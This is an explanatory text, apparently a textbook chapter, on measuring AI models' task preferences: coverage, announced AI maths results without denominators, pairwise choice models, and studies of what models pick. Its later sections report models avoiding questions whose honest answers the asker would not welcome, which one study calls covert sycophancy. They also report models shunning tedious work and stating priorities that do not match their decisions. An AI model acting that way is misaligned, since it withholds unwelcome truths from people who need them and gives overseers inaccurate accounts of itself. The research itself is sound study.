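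Experiments with real models show the effect of changing only the rule for declining. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two confidence scores for Qwen-7B, a small language model, on a science test called ARC-Challenge. One score came from the average likelihood of the words in the answer, and the other from asking the model to check its own answer. When the model answered 80% of the questions, its error rate was 36.9% with the likelihood score and 27.1% with self-checking. The share of questions it could answer while keeping errors to 10% rose from 0.9% to 46.3% with self-checking. Self-checking helped less on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where it cut the error rate from 44.4% to 39.5% when the model answered 80% of the questions. A different likelihood score lowered it to 37.5%.

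Because of this trade-off, researchers compare systems at the same coverage, or over the whole curve of risk against coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that a model trained to decline has one fixed coverage, while a system with a threshold can be set to any coverage. The paper therefore adjusts the threshold until both answer the same share of questions, then compares their error rates.

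Such a comparison is rarely possible for agents that choose their own work. Coverage is the share of a known list of questions that a system answers, and an agent with an open-ended choice of tasks has no such list. Coverage also doesn't show which questions the system answered. Model X would have 67% coverage whether it skipped the hard questions or the easy ones, but its accuracy would be 77.5% in the first case and 40% in the second. Research on selective prediction usually assumes that a system declines a question because it is unsure, but an agent may skip a task for reasons unrelated to its chance of success.

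### Announced solutions and missing denominators

The public often can't even calculate a completion rate for AI discoveries, because it hears only about the successes. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that most evidence about AI in mathematics did not come from controlled conditions and that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom likewise call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Companies also often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much people helped and how close the problem was to published work.

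Ten announced solutions could come from 20 attempts with a success rate of 50%, or from 1,000 attempts with a rate of 1%. Occasional reports of failure aren't enough to reveal the rate. Suppose a tool succeeds 2% of the time, and its users announce 90% of their successes and 1% of their failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, they announce 180 successes and 98 failures. A reader who calculated the success rate from those announcements would get about 65%.

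People also choose which of their own results to show when they can. Bowdoin College in Maine let applicants decide whether to submit their scores on the SAT, a standard American admissions test. Bauerlein reports in *More Facts, Fewer Hopes* (2012) that those who withheld their scores had averaged 120 points less than those who submitted them. The average of the submitted scores was accurate for the people who submitted them but too high for the class as a whole.

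In mathematics, AI's success rate can look very different once failed attempts are counted. In January 2026, Tao (2026) recommended a public database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record both failed and successful AI attempts on open problems. Tao said the database showed a true success rate of only one or two percent on Erdős problems. With more than 600 problems open, even that rate would yield about six to twelve solutions, enough for a steady supply of headlines. One such headline, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, was about a proof that Tao called perhaps the clearest case yet of AI solving an open problem.

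That rate is now badly out of date, but a success rate still needs a denominator. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model when it released 722 papers on 372 open problems in October 2026. The papers therefore covered about 9% of the problems posed. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, so the rate for full solutions was about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%, but for a different set of problems, so the difference doesn't imply that the model got worse. Leech and colleagues also note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used, so it is unclear how much people helped with the rest.

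The denominator is known when a test has a fixed list of problems, as FrontierMath Erdős does with its 68. Tao points to another such test, First Proof, whose second round used ten research problems that their contributors had solved but never posted online. Four AI systems tried them, and expert referees passed at least one solution for each of seven problems. That total combines the four systems' results, so each system may have solved fewer than seven.

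Knowing the total number of problems attempted would still not explain why those problems were chosen. Solved problems may be mostly easy because AI fails at the hard ones, or because its users mostly try easy ones. Distinguishing these explanations requires a count of attempts at each kind of problem. If people picked the problems, as OpenAI did with its 4,000, that count reflects their choices rather than the model's.

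### Does a sensible agent pick what it does best?

A reasonable objection is that a sensible agent will pick the task it is most likely to finish, so its success rates predict its choices. In symbols, q is 1 for the task with the highest p and 0 for the rest. Model B, which usually chooses the installation guide, comes close to this.

Some evidence from exams supports the objection. Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996), in *Choice Among Essay Topics*, had history students name the topic they preferred and then write on both. Essays on the preferred topic scored about a third of a standard deviation higher. Culpepper and Balamuta (2015), in *A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests*, had people answer two questions and choose one, with money at stake. Their choices fitted their measured ability. Thissen and Wainer (1992), in *Choosing*, argued that examiners might measure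 proficiency as reliably by knowing only which questions a candidate chose as by marking the answers.

But the objection holds only if the agent knows its own success rates. In the history exams, 32% of the students in US history and 29% in European history scored higher on the topic they had not preferred. Essay marks are noisy, so some of these students probably chose well and were unlucky. In a 1939 experiment by Meyer, students answered five questions and named one answer to leave out. Dovell and Buhr report that 40% of one group and 46% of another would have scored higher if they had left out their worst answer instead. Students choosing at random would have been wrong about 80% of the time, so these students knew something about their own strengths, but not enough for an observer to predict their choices from their marks. Developers can't assume that models know their own success rates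 either.

Ability may also affect how well someone chooses, though not always in the same direction. In the experiment by Thissen and colleagues, stronger students tended to prefer the easier question, apparently because they could see that it was easier. Patterson cites a study by Fitzpatrick and Yen in which the pupils in grades 3 and 5 who chose the easiest questions tended to be weaker. The pattern was less clear in grade 8, where strong pupils also chose an easy question.

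The objection also assumes that the agent values success above everything else. Suppose model X knows its success rates exactly and cares only about points, with successes again worth 1, 3 and 10. Its best choice then depends on what a failed attempt costs:

| Cost of a failure | Average value: easy | Medium | Hard | Best pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.80 | 2.00 | Hard |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.20 | Medium |
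| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.40 | Easy |

X chooses sensibly in every row. With no penalty for failure, it should pick the tasks it fails 80% of the time, which is the opposite of what the objection predicts. Predicting its choice requires knowing what it values and what it loses by failing, as well as what it can do. In Culpepper and Balamuta's experiment, the payouts gave people a reason to choose by ability, and the researchers credit the result to the payouts together with the design. Outside such an experiment, there may be no set payoffs, or the agent may not respond to them. An agent that valued only success and was free to choose any goal could complete nearly 100% by repeating one it had already reached.

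Finally, the agent must have no other tastes or habits. In *Giving a Choice of Topics on a Test of Basic Writing Skills* (1992), Farnum, Fowles and colleagues asked undergraduates how much they liked each of 20 essay topics, then had them write on topics they liked more and less. Students' preferences differed widely but had little if any relation to their scores. The order of the questions can also matter. Patterson describes an English literature exam in which candidates tended to choose questions that came earlier on the paper.

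Such tastes should matter most when the success rates are close together. A simple model of choice makes this visible:

qᵢ is proportional to exp(βpᵢ + tᵢ)

Here β is the weight the agent gives to success and tᵢ is its taste for task i. Suppose β is 10. With success rates of 95% and 60% and no tastes, the agent picks the easy task 33 times as often as the medium one. With a taste of 1 for the medium task, it still picks the easy one 12 times as often. If the success rates are instead 99% and 97%, the agent without tastes picks the easy task only 1.2 times as often, and the agent with the same taste for the medium task picks the medium one more than twice as often. The numbers are invented, but they show that a high weight on success has little effect when the agent would succeed at almost any task. As models improve and can reliably do more of the tasks on a menu, their success rates will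 therefore be less useful for predicting which task they pick.

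## Measuring which tasks a model picks

To measure q, a tester has to offer the model a choice of tasks and record which one it picks. The library team did this by showing models A and B its list a hundred times each. But those counts describe only one list in one order, and contain little information about jobs the model rarely picked. Researchers therefore often offer tasks two at a time and combine the results.

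### A choice experiment step by step

The tester first chooses a set of tasks to offer the model. *Dangerous Propensity Evaluations*, another part of CeSIA's textbook, recommends using only tasks the model can do and describing them in wording that doesn't favour any of them. Otherwise the model may avoid a task because it can't do it, or pick one because the description makes it sound important. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used 6,000 tasks from five existing collections, which included maths problems and harmful requests.

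The tester then shows the model the tasks in pairs, each in both orders. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, also used four wordings of each question and random labels for the options. With 50 items per experiment, they had 1,225 pairs, each in eight versions, so repeating every version ten times would take 98,000 trials. Their items were jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes, but the same procedure works for tasks.

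In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) studied task choices by 20 models. They told each model to give its choice on the first line and then start work on that task. For long office tasks, they cut the work off after 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to save money, but the model didn't know this when it chose. They compare the design to experiments in which people receive what they choose and so have a reason to choose honestly. The comparison is imperfect, because a person who picks a dull job loses time, and nobody knows whether a model loses anything comparable. Still, the tester can check whether the model did the task it named.

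Each trial should begin in a fresh session so that earlier work can't influence the choice. The tester repeats the trials because the same prompt can produce different answers. A language model computes a score u for every possible next token and picks a token with probability proportional to exp(u/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. If the letter A scores 1 point more than B and all other tokens have negligible probability, the model answers A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. Near zero it almost always answers A. How often a model picks a task therefore depends on the temperature, which testers should report.

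Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this rule has the same mathematical form as a standard economic model of human choice. With open-weight models, they could read the scores directly instead of repeating trials. This shortcut works when the whole answer is one token, but a model that reasons before it chooses may decide differently.

### From picks to scores

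The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise picks into one score, s, for each task:

P(i over j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory. A computer searches for the scores that make the observed picks most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so the tester can set one score to zero.

Suppose model B picks the guide over the bug in 88% of trials, the guide over the import function in 83%, and the import function over the bug in 60%. If the bug's score is set to 0, the import function scores 0.41 and the guide 2.01. These two scores reproduce all three percentages, which would be impossible if the choices were inconsistent.

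Many researchers convert the scores to the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. The conversion multiplies s by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and for a gap of D points the formula becomes

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A gap of 200 points means the model picks the higher-rated task 76% of the time, and a gap of 600 points means 97%. For model B, the guide is about 350 points above the bug.

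*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the older Thurstone model, in which each option's value varies along a bell curve and the option with the higher value on a given occasion is chosen. The probability of choosing i over j is P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/√(vᵢ + vⱼ)), where μ is an option's average value, v is its variance and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If all options vary equally, the results are usually close to those of the Bradley–Terry model.

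With 500 options there are 124,750 pairs, too many for most budgets. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes an experiment that used only 12,500 comparisons over five rounds, with an adaptive procedure choosing the pairs. Skipping pairs is safe only if a chain of comparisons still links all the tasks. Wang and colleagues split their 200 questions into 20 separate groups, each with one question from every category. This design lets them compare categories, but a score gap between two questions in different groups depends on the fitting method, because no chain of comparisons connects them. The fitting method must also penalise extreme scores, since a task that wins every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score.

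Finally, the tester checks whether the scores predict choices that were not used to fit them. It is best to leave out whole pairs, as Chawla and colleagues do, because if the tester leaves out only some trials of a pair, the scores have already been fitted to other trials of the same choice. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses a ranking only if it correctly predicts at least 85% of choices on held-out pairs, and all 28 of its rankings passed.

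Gilg and colleagues tried a harder test on Google's Gemma-3-27B. They trained a simple program to estimate a task's score from the model's internal activity while it read the task. The estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores of new tasks, and 0.83 when the program had not been trained on any tasks on the same topic. The researchers then added the pattern the program had found to the model's activity for one task and subtracted it for the other. The model picked a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on which task had the pattern added and which had it subtracted. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect. This is good evidence that the scores track something the model uses when it chooses.

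### Position bias

Many models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. The usual correction adds a term α to the formula:

P(first over second) = σ(s_first − s_second + α)

If the two tasks have equal scores and α is worth 200 Elo points, the model picks the first task 76% of the time. Wang and colleagues found much larger biases on office tasks, where Meta's Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by 639 points. Models that always or sometimes reason before answering had an average bias of 101 points on these tasks, compared with 417 for models that don't. The direction of the bias can also change with the type of task. Llama 3.1 8B slightly favoured the second option when choosing between short questions, but strongly favoured the first when choosing between office tasks.

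Showing the tasks in both orders helps, but averaging the percentages makes preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose a model prefers task i by 100 points and has a bias of 200 points towards the first position. It picks i 85% of the time when i comes first and 36% when it comes second. The average is 60%, but a model without the bias would pick i 64% of the time. Buchanan and Foster avoid this error by averaging the point gaps instead, which gives (300 − 100)/2 = 100. With Llama's bias of 964 points, a model with the same preference would pick i 99.8% of the time when i comes first and 0.7% when it comes second. The correction still works in principle, but the tester would need a very large number of trials to detect the preference.

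Buchanan and Foster also included pairs of identical investment portfolios, where any departure from an even split must come from position or label. Several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, chose the same label almost every time. But all twelve models they tested favoured the better portfolio when one had both a higher return and a lower risk, so position matters most when the options are close.

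Whether to remove the bias depends on what the tester wants to know. A researcher studying a model's preference for bug fixes should remove it. The library team should leave it in when forecasting what the model will do, because the team will give the model an ordinary list, whose order can affect the choice.

### Opting out and spreading picks

A forced choice ranks two tasks but doesn't show whether the model would take either if it could decline. To find out, a tester can add an opt-out and set its score to zero. The probability of picking task i then becomes exp(sᵢ) / (1 + exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)), where the 1 represents the opt-out. If two tasks have scores of 1 and 0, the model declines 21% of the time. If they have scores of −2 and −3, it declines 84% of the time. In a forced choice, it would pick the higher-scoring task 73% of the time in both cases.

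Some models in effect opt out without an invitation. Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse to choose, especially in hard moral cases, or say that they are picking at random. Their formula therefore includes a probability a that the choice is a coin flip:

P(i over j) = a/2 + (1 − a) σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Without this term, occasional coin flips would make strong preferences look weaker.

Testers may also want to measure how widely a model spreads its picks. They usually use entropy, H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, which is zero if the model always picks the same task and highest if it picks all tasks equally often. Exp(H) gives an effective number of tasks, which is 2.1 for model B's picks of 10%, 15% and 75% and 2.2 for model A's picks of 70%, 20% and 10%. These values are nearly the same even though the models' most-picked tasks differ, so testers should report entropy alongside the list of picks.

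### Choices that go in circles

A single score per task implies a single ranking. If a model usually picks the bug over the import function, the import function over the guide, and the guide over the bug, its choices form an intransitive cycle, and no ranking fits them. A quarter of all sets of three tasks will form cycles if a model picks at random, or if it always picks the first option and the order is random. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of sets for the largest models they tested, though their options were states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, not tasks.

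Cycles can also come from a mixture of consistent rankings. Suppose a model ranks the jobs as follows, each in a third of its runs:

- bug, import function, guide
- import function, guide, bug
- guide, bug, import function

Each run makes sense by itself, but over many runs the model picks the bug over the import function, the import function over the guide, and the guide over the bug, each two-thirds of the time. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three jobs the same score and predict an even split for every pair.

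Chawla and colleagues looked for such mixtures in seven open-weight models. They first tested a weaker requirement than perfect consistency. If a model follows a single ranking with ordinary random noise, and it picks i over j 70% of the time and j over k 80% of the time, then it should pick i over k at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even within a single wording and order.

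They then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model and calculated the effective number of rankings as exp(H), where H is the entropy of the rankings' weights. On moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, this number was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Mixtures predicted held-out pairs better than a single ranking did for these dilemmas and for isotope half-lives, but little or no better for jokes and city populations.

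A model can have more than one ranking without having more than one set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also had several rankings of American cities by population, which is a matter of fact. Denver came third in some and 41st in the one with the most weight, so the mixture here apparently reflected confused knowledge. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared between comparisons could look like separate rankings.

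### Red buses and blue buses

Testers often want to use pairwise scores to predict choices from a longer menu. The natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model is

qᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ),

where the sum covers every task on the menu. Model B's scores give 10% for the bug, 15% for the import function and 75% for the guide, the same as its picks from the full list. The formula assumes that adding an option never changes the odds between the others, a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

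A standard example from economics shows how this can fail. A commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The formula gives each of the three options a probability of one third, but a commuter who doesn't care about colour would still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses.

The library team could have the same problem if it split the guide into two nearly identical jobs, one for Windows users and one for Mac users. If both had the old guide's score, the formula would predict that model B picks one or the other 86% of the time and the bug only 6%. But if model B first decides between documentation and code, it would still pick the bug 10% of the time. One remedy is to group similar tasks and model the choice in two stages, first the group and then the task.

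Buchanan and Foster tested a related case with real models. They added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the other two, which should not have changed the odds between the original two. They scored each comparison from 0 to 1, where 1 meant those odds stayed the same. Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4. In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 would mean the odds changed by a factor of about 15. The order of the models' preferences was more stable than their strength. Testers can therefore trust a ranking from pairwise choices more than the exact percentages those choices imply for a longer list. If the percentages matter, it is better to test the longer list directly.

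### Separating taste from competence

Even a well-fitted score doesn't show how much of a preference comes from the model's success rates and how much from its tastes. A tester can separate the two by offering tasks that the model does equally well. This is stricter than requiring that the model can do every task, since tasks with success rates of 60% and 95% would both qualify. The tester could measure the model's success rate on each task in a large pool and keep only the tasks with rates close to 95%. With 100 attempts per task, each estimate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. But tasks with equal success rates can still differ in length or effort, and choices between easy tasks may reveal little about choices between hard ones.

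The alternative is to keep a mixed pool and fit a pairwise version of the earlier formula exp(βp + t), which combined success rates with tastes:

logit P(i over j) = γ(pᵢ − pⱼ) + δ(xᵢ − xⱼ)

The logit of a probability P is ln(P/(1 − P)), so applying σ to the right-hand side gives P. The weight γ corresponds to β in the earlier formula. Instead of a general taste for each task, the tester records a feature x, such as tedium, and δ measures how that feature affects choice when success rates are equal.

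As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model sorts lists correctly 95% of the time and writes acceptable crossword clues 60% of the time. Let x be 1 for sorting, which is tedious, and 0 for writing clues. With γ = 2 and a tedium penalty of 1.5 (δ = −1.5), the logit for picking sorting is

2 × 0.35 − 1.5 = 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8,

and P = 1/(1 + e^0.8) = 31%. The model picks the task it is better at less than a third of the time. Without the tedium penalty it would pick it 67% of the time.

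A tester who left out competence would estimate the penalty at 0.8, about half its true size, because the model's skill at sorting offsets part of it. The tester can correct this by adding a pair of tasks with equal success rates. The model would pick the tedious task in that pair 18% of the time, which is a logit of −1.5. The two logits differ by 0.7, and dividing that by the competence gap of 0.35 recovers γ = 2.

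This calculation is possible because tedium and success don't always go together in the pool. If the model did well on every tedious task, no amount of data could separate γ from δ. An apparent effect of tedium may come from another feature, such as length. The measured p may also differ from the model's own estimate of its success rate.

Mistakes can also look like preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied games in which a player's own payoff conflicts with the group's interests. A player who takes too much from a shared resource may be selfish or may not be looking ahead. The researchers therefore estimated preferences together with short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move, and random lapses. The combined model predicted new choices better than one that assumed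 perfect planning.

### Stated and revealed preference

Asking is a quicker way to measure preferences, but economists have long distrusted it. In 1948 Paul Samuelson set out a theory of consumers based on what they buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. Later researchers, including John List and Craig Gallet in 2001, compared what people say they would pay with what they actually pay and found systematic differences.

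A model's *stated preference* is what it says it would choose, and its *revealed preference* is what it chooses when it must then do the chosen task. Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured stated preferences, since a model doesn't receive the outcome it says it would like, such as getting a parrot. Asking is easy and covers outcomes that no experimenter could arrange, but the answers may not predict behaviour.

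In one set of experiments, the trust that models expressed did not match their behavior. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on documents that described AI users as either helpful to others or exploitative. The copies trained on documents about exploitative users expressed the least trust in people on a questionnaire, but in a simulated game they sent more money to strangers than the original model did. No real money was involved, so the game was only partly a test of revealed preference.

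*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether stated preferences affect how well a model works. Each pair of prompts set the same task, but one promised an outcome the model had ranked high if it succeeded, and the other promised one it had ranked low. Judges then compared the work without knowing which prompt had produced it. Wang and colleagues report no reliable effect on performance, even though every ranking had passed the 85% check, which shows only that a ranking predicts more answers of the same kind.

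### Inferring costs from decisions

When outcomes are uncertain, even a revealed choice is ambiguous, because it depends on what the model expects as well as on what it values. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, deal with this by asking for the model's beliefs and its decisions separately. They gave models medical cases and three options: diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. In a separate prompt they asked for the probability, b, that the patient was ill. The expected costs of the options are then

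- diagnose the illness: (1 − b) × cost of a false alarm
- rule it out: b × cost of a missed illness
- defer: cost of deferring

Suppose b is 20%, a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 10 and deferring costs 0.5. The expected costs are 0.8, 2 and 0.5, so the model should defer. If it rules the illness out instead, it may put a lower cost on missed illnesses or it may think that the illness is very unlikely. Knowing b allows the researchers to tell these apart. They fitted the costs that made each model's decisions most probable, using the same kind of formula as for menus:

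P(option) is proportional to exp(−expected cost)

The researchers also asked each model what costs it used. The table shows how often each model chose the best option under its stated costs and under the fitted costs. For the last two columns, the researchers added a probability of illness to the prompt and refitted the costs.

| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted, with the model's own probability in the prompt | Fitted, with the true probability in the prompt |
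|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

The models made fairly coherent decisions but described their own priorities poorly. They tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm, compared with the costs their decisions implied. The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because the researchers estimated them from the decisions they were trying to match. High consistency can also be easy to achieve when a model defers almost every time, as happened in some settings, because a deferral cost near zero is enough to explain those decisions. The beliefs seem to be a smaller problem, since random errors that shifted them by about 10% changed the typical cost ratios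 by no more than 2.5%.

Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved towards the requested ones, but they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. Supplying a probability also made the models more decisive, as if the cost of deferring had risen, although the prompt contained nothing about costs.

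A tester could adapt this method to task choice by asking a model how likely it is to succeed at each task and using the answers in place of the measured probability of success, p. It would be better to ask in a separate session, because a model that has just read its own estimates may choose differently.

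## What models pick from a menu and in free time

In a study published in August 2026, Wang and colleagues compared the preferences of 20 models from ten developers, ranging from Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models. The researchers made the models choose between two lengths of the same task, two questions to answer, or two pieces of office work. They also ran sessions with no menu. To see whether preferences change with ability, they compared the results with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability (these models scored between 12 and 57).

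### Short and long versions of the same task

The first experiment used six types of task. Three were tedious: converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, converting numbers to Roman numerals, and putting words in alphabetical order. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, inventing metaphors, and making up joke meanings for acronyms. In each trial, the model chose between a list of items and one twice as long, such as sorting 40 words or 80, and had to complete the list it picked. For most types, the choices ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160. Metaphors take more words each, so their choices ranged from 1 versus 2 to 16 versus 32. Each model went through 900 trials.

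A model might pick the shorter list simply because it tends to write as little as possible. Wang and colleagues therefore compared tedious and creative tasks that needed the same amount of writing. For each model and type of task, they fitted the curve

P(shorter) = σ(a + b · log₂T)

where T is the average number of tokens the model uses for the shorter list, a sets the starting level, and b measures how quickly the model turns to the shorter list as the work grows. They averaged each curve over the model's usual range of lengths, then subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. The result is the model's tedium gap.

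Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is −5 and b is 1 for sorting. The model then picks the shorter list half the time when that list takes 32 tokens and 88% of the time when it takes 128. On average, it picks the shorter list 83% of the time between 32 and 512 tokens. If it picks the shorter creative task half the time at every length, the gap is 0.83 − 0.50 = 0.33.

The models usually picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this gap tended to be larger for more capable models. The correlation between the gap and the capability index was 0.83 (p = 0.01) among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 (p = 0.10) among the nine that never do. With so few models, these figures are rough. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.96 for the reasoning models and from slightly below zero to 0.9 for the others.

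Among reasoning models, the gap grew because more capable models picked both shorter tedious lists and longer creative ones. Among models without reasoning, it grew mostly because the tedious lists got shorter. A preference for saving tokens would not explain the longer creative lists, so they are good evidence that something other than length affects the choice.

But the prompts didn't mention anyone who needed the work. A model might do the smaller number of Roman numerals because 160 of them seem useless, and still do all 160 for a user who needs them. Kumar and colleagues later built a pool of 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks, and varied the wording so that the work benefits a user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. Researchers can use this to tell a dislike of tedium from a dislike of pointless work.

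### Which questions models answer

For the second experiment, Wang and colleagues started with a public collection of 537,360 questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website. A language model sorted 40,000 of them by type and flagged those that were harmful or hard to answer. A person then picked 180 of the unflagged questions, 20 for each of nine types, including explaining a concept, troubleshooting, relationship advice, recommendations and ethical judgements.

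The researchers added a tenth category, called leisure. To create its questions, they let models write whatever they liked, then had Llama 3.3 70B write a Quora-style question that each text might answer. For example, an essay about the hidden complexity of fungi became a casual question about what makes fungi so special. Each model then picked and answered one question from each of 900 pairs, in which the two questions came from different categories.

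Leisure came first for nearly every model, often by hundreds of Elo points, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting. Recommendations and ethical judgements had strongly negative scores in all 20 models. The gap between a model's top and bottom categories was typically more than 600 points. At a gap of 600, a model would pick the top category over the bottom one about 97% of the time. Preferences were also similar across models, with a median rank correlation between two models of 0.79 for categories and 0.63 for individual questions, where 1 means identical order.

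The leisure result has a weakness because a language model, Llama, wrote all the leisure questions and people wrote all the others. The researchers told Llama to imitate real users, including their blunt phrasing and casual grammar, but the models may still have responded to traces of machine writing. Adding machine-written questions about troubleshooting or recommendations would show how much of leisure's lead comes from its subject matter.

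The researchers also used 514 questions to estimate how much each of 15 features makes a question more or less attractive, holding the other features constant. The table shows the four features that they connect most closely with safety and helpfulness, or that had the largest effect. The last column converts each effect into a probability with the Elo formula.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | How often a model would pick it over a similar question without the feature |
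|---|---|---|
| A good answer could help a lot | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| The asker would probably not welcome an honest answer | −310 | 14% |
| Explicit obscenity | −463 | 7% |

The models also favoured well-written questions and questions from people who sounded distressed.

Wang and colleagues describe the aversion to unwelcome truths as covert sycophancy. They suggest that training may have stopped models from openly flattering users without removing the underlying tendency, so models now avoid the question instead. The models' choices are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. In every trial the model could choose a different question, which a chatbot can't do when a user asks it only one. The researchers also didn't test whether models were less honest when they did answer an uncomfortable question. The finding matters more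 for an agent that picks which customer messages to answer, because the customers who most need bad news might wait longest.

These effects also depend on labels that the 20 models supplied. The models' agreement averaged 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.82 for obscenity, 0.57 for unwelcome truths and 0.30 for ambiguity. The obscenity estimate is imprecise despite the high agreement, because 94% of the labels for that feature were "none", which leaves few questions for estimating the effect.

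The main estimates of each model's preferences use that model's own labels. This could be circular if a model labels an honest answer unwelcome for the same reason that it avoids the question. Using the majority label from all 20 models gave the same broad pattern, which makes circularity less of a worry, but the effects under the two methods correlated at only 0.64. Obscenity and unwelcome truths were among the features whose effects differed most, and models avoided both more strongly under their own labels. The directions of the effects in the table are therefore more reliable than their exact sizes.

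### Which office work models choose

The third experiment used GDPval, a set of tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. Wang and colleagues took 20 tasks from each of nine economic sectors and gave each model 720 pairs. For each pair, they told the model that it would be assigned one of the two tasks, asked which it preferred, and then required it to begin work on its choice.

Professional, scientific and technical services scored highest. Manufacturing and health care scored close to zero, while real estate, retail, and finance and insurance had negative scores. The models' rankings were less alike for sectors than for questions, with rank correlations of around 0.5 to 0.6. For some pairs of models, the correlation was near zero or slightly negative. Models tended to have rankings similar to those of other models of comparable strength, so a user who replaces an old model with a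 much better one should not expect the same order of priorities.

More capable models also had clearer preferences. For questions, capability correlated at −0.67 with the frequency of circular choices and at 0.51 with the strength of preferences. For office tasks, the correlation between capability and the strength of preferences was similar (r = 0.55). When the researchers left out models with a strong position bias, the correlation between capability and circular choices remained for questions (r = −0.60, p = 0.02) but was weak for office tasks (r = −0.25, p = 0.42). Better models may therefore appear more coherent in choosing office work partly because they are less likely to pick whichever task comes first.

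### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic had run a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in 2025, and reported the results in the model's system card, a document that describes the tests a developer ran on a model. The menu contained computer-generated tasks of varying difficulty, topic, type and expected impact, along with open invitations such as "Do anything you like" and ways to opt out such as "Do nothing". Given two options at a time, Claude completed the one it preferred. Anthropic calculated Elo ratings for the options over 75 rounds, setting the average rating of the opt-outs to zero.

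The opt-outs scored higher than 87.2% of the harmful tasks and 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. This suggests that Claude would usually rather do nothing than do a harmful task. Claude also preferred open invitations to specific tasks and slightly preferred easier tasks, but a task's topic and type made no consistent difference.

In a related test, Anthropic created 850 simulated users and let Claude end its conversations with them at any time. Claude was most likely to leave early when users asked for harmful or sexual content or for help violating someone's privacy. It was least likely to leave conversations about coding, legal advice or explaining a concept. Because the two tests agree, the aversion to harm is less likely to have come only from the wording of the menu.

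The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a much larger experiment. Anthropic generated 3,600 tasks, basing 3,170 of them on what people ask Claude to do. The other 430 covered special topics, including harmful requests and tasks that let the model choose its own subject. Testing every pair would have required almost 6.5 million comparisons. Anthropic instead used 50 rounds of the Swiss system, a chess tournament format that pairs competitors with similar scores. If every task appeared once per round, that makes 90,000 comparisons.

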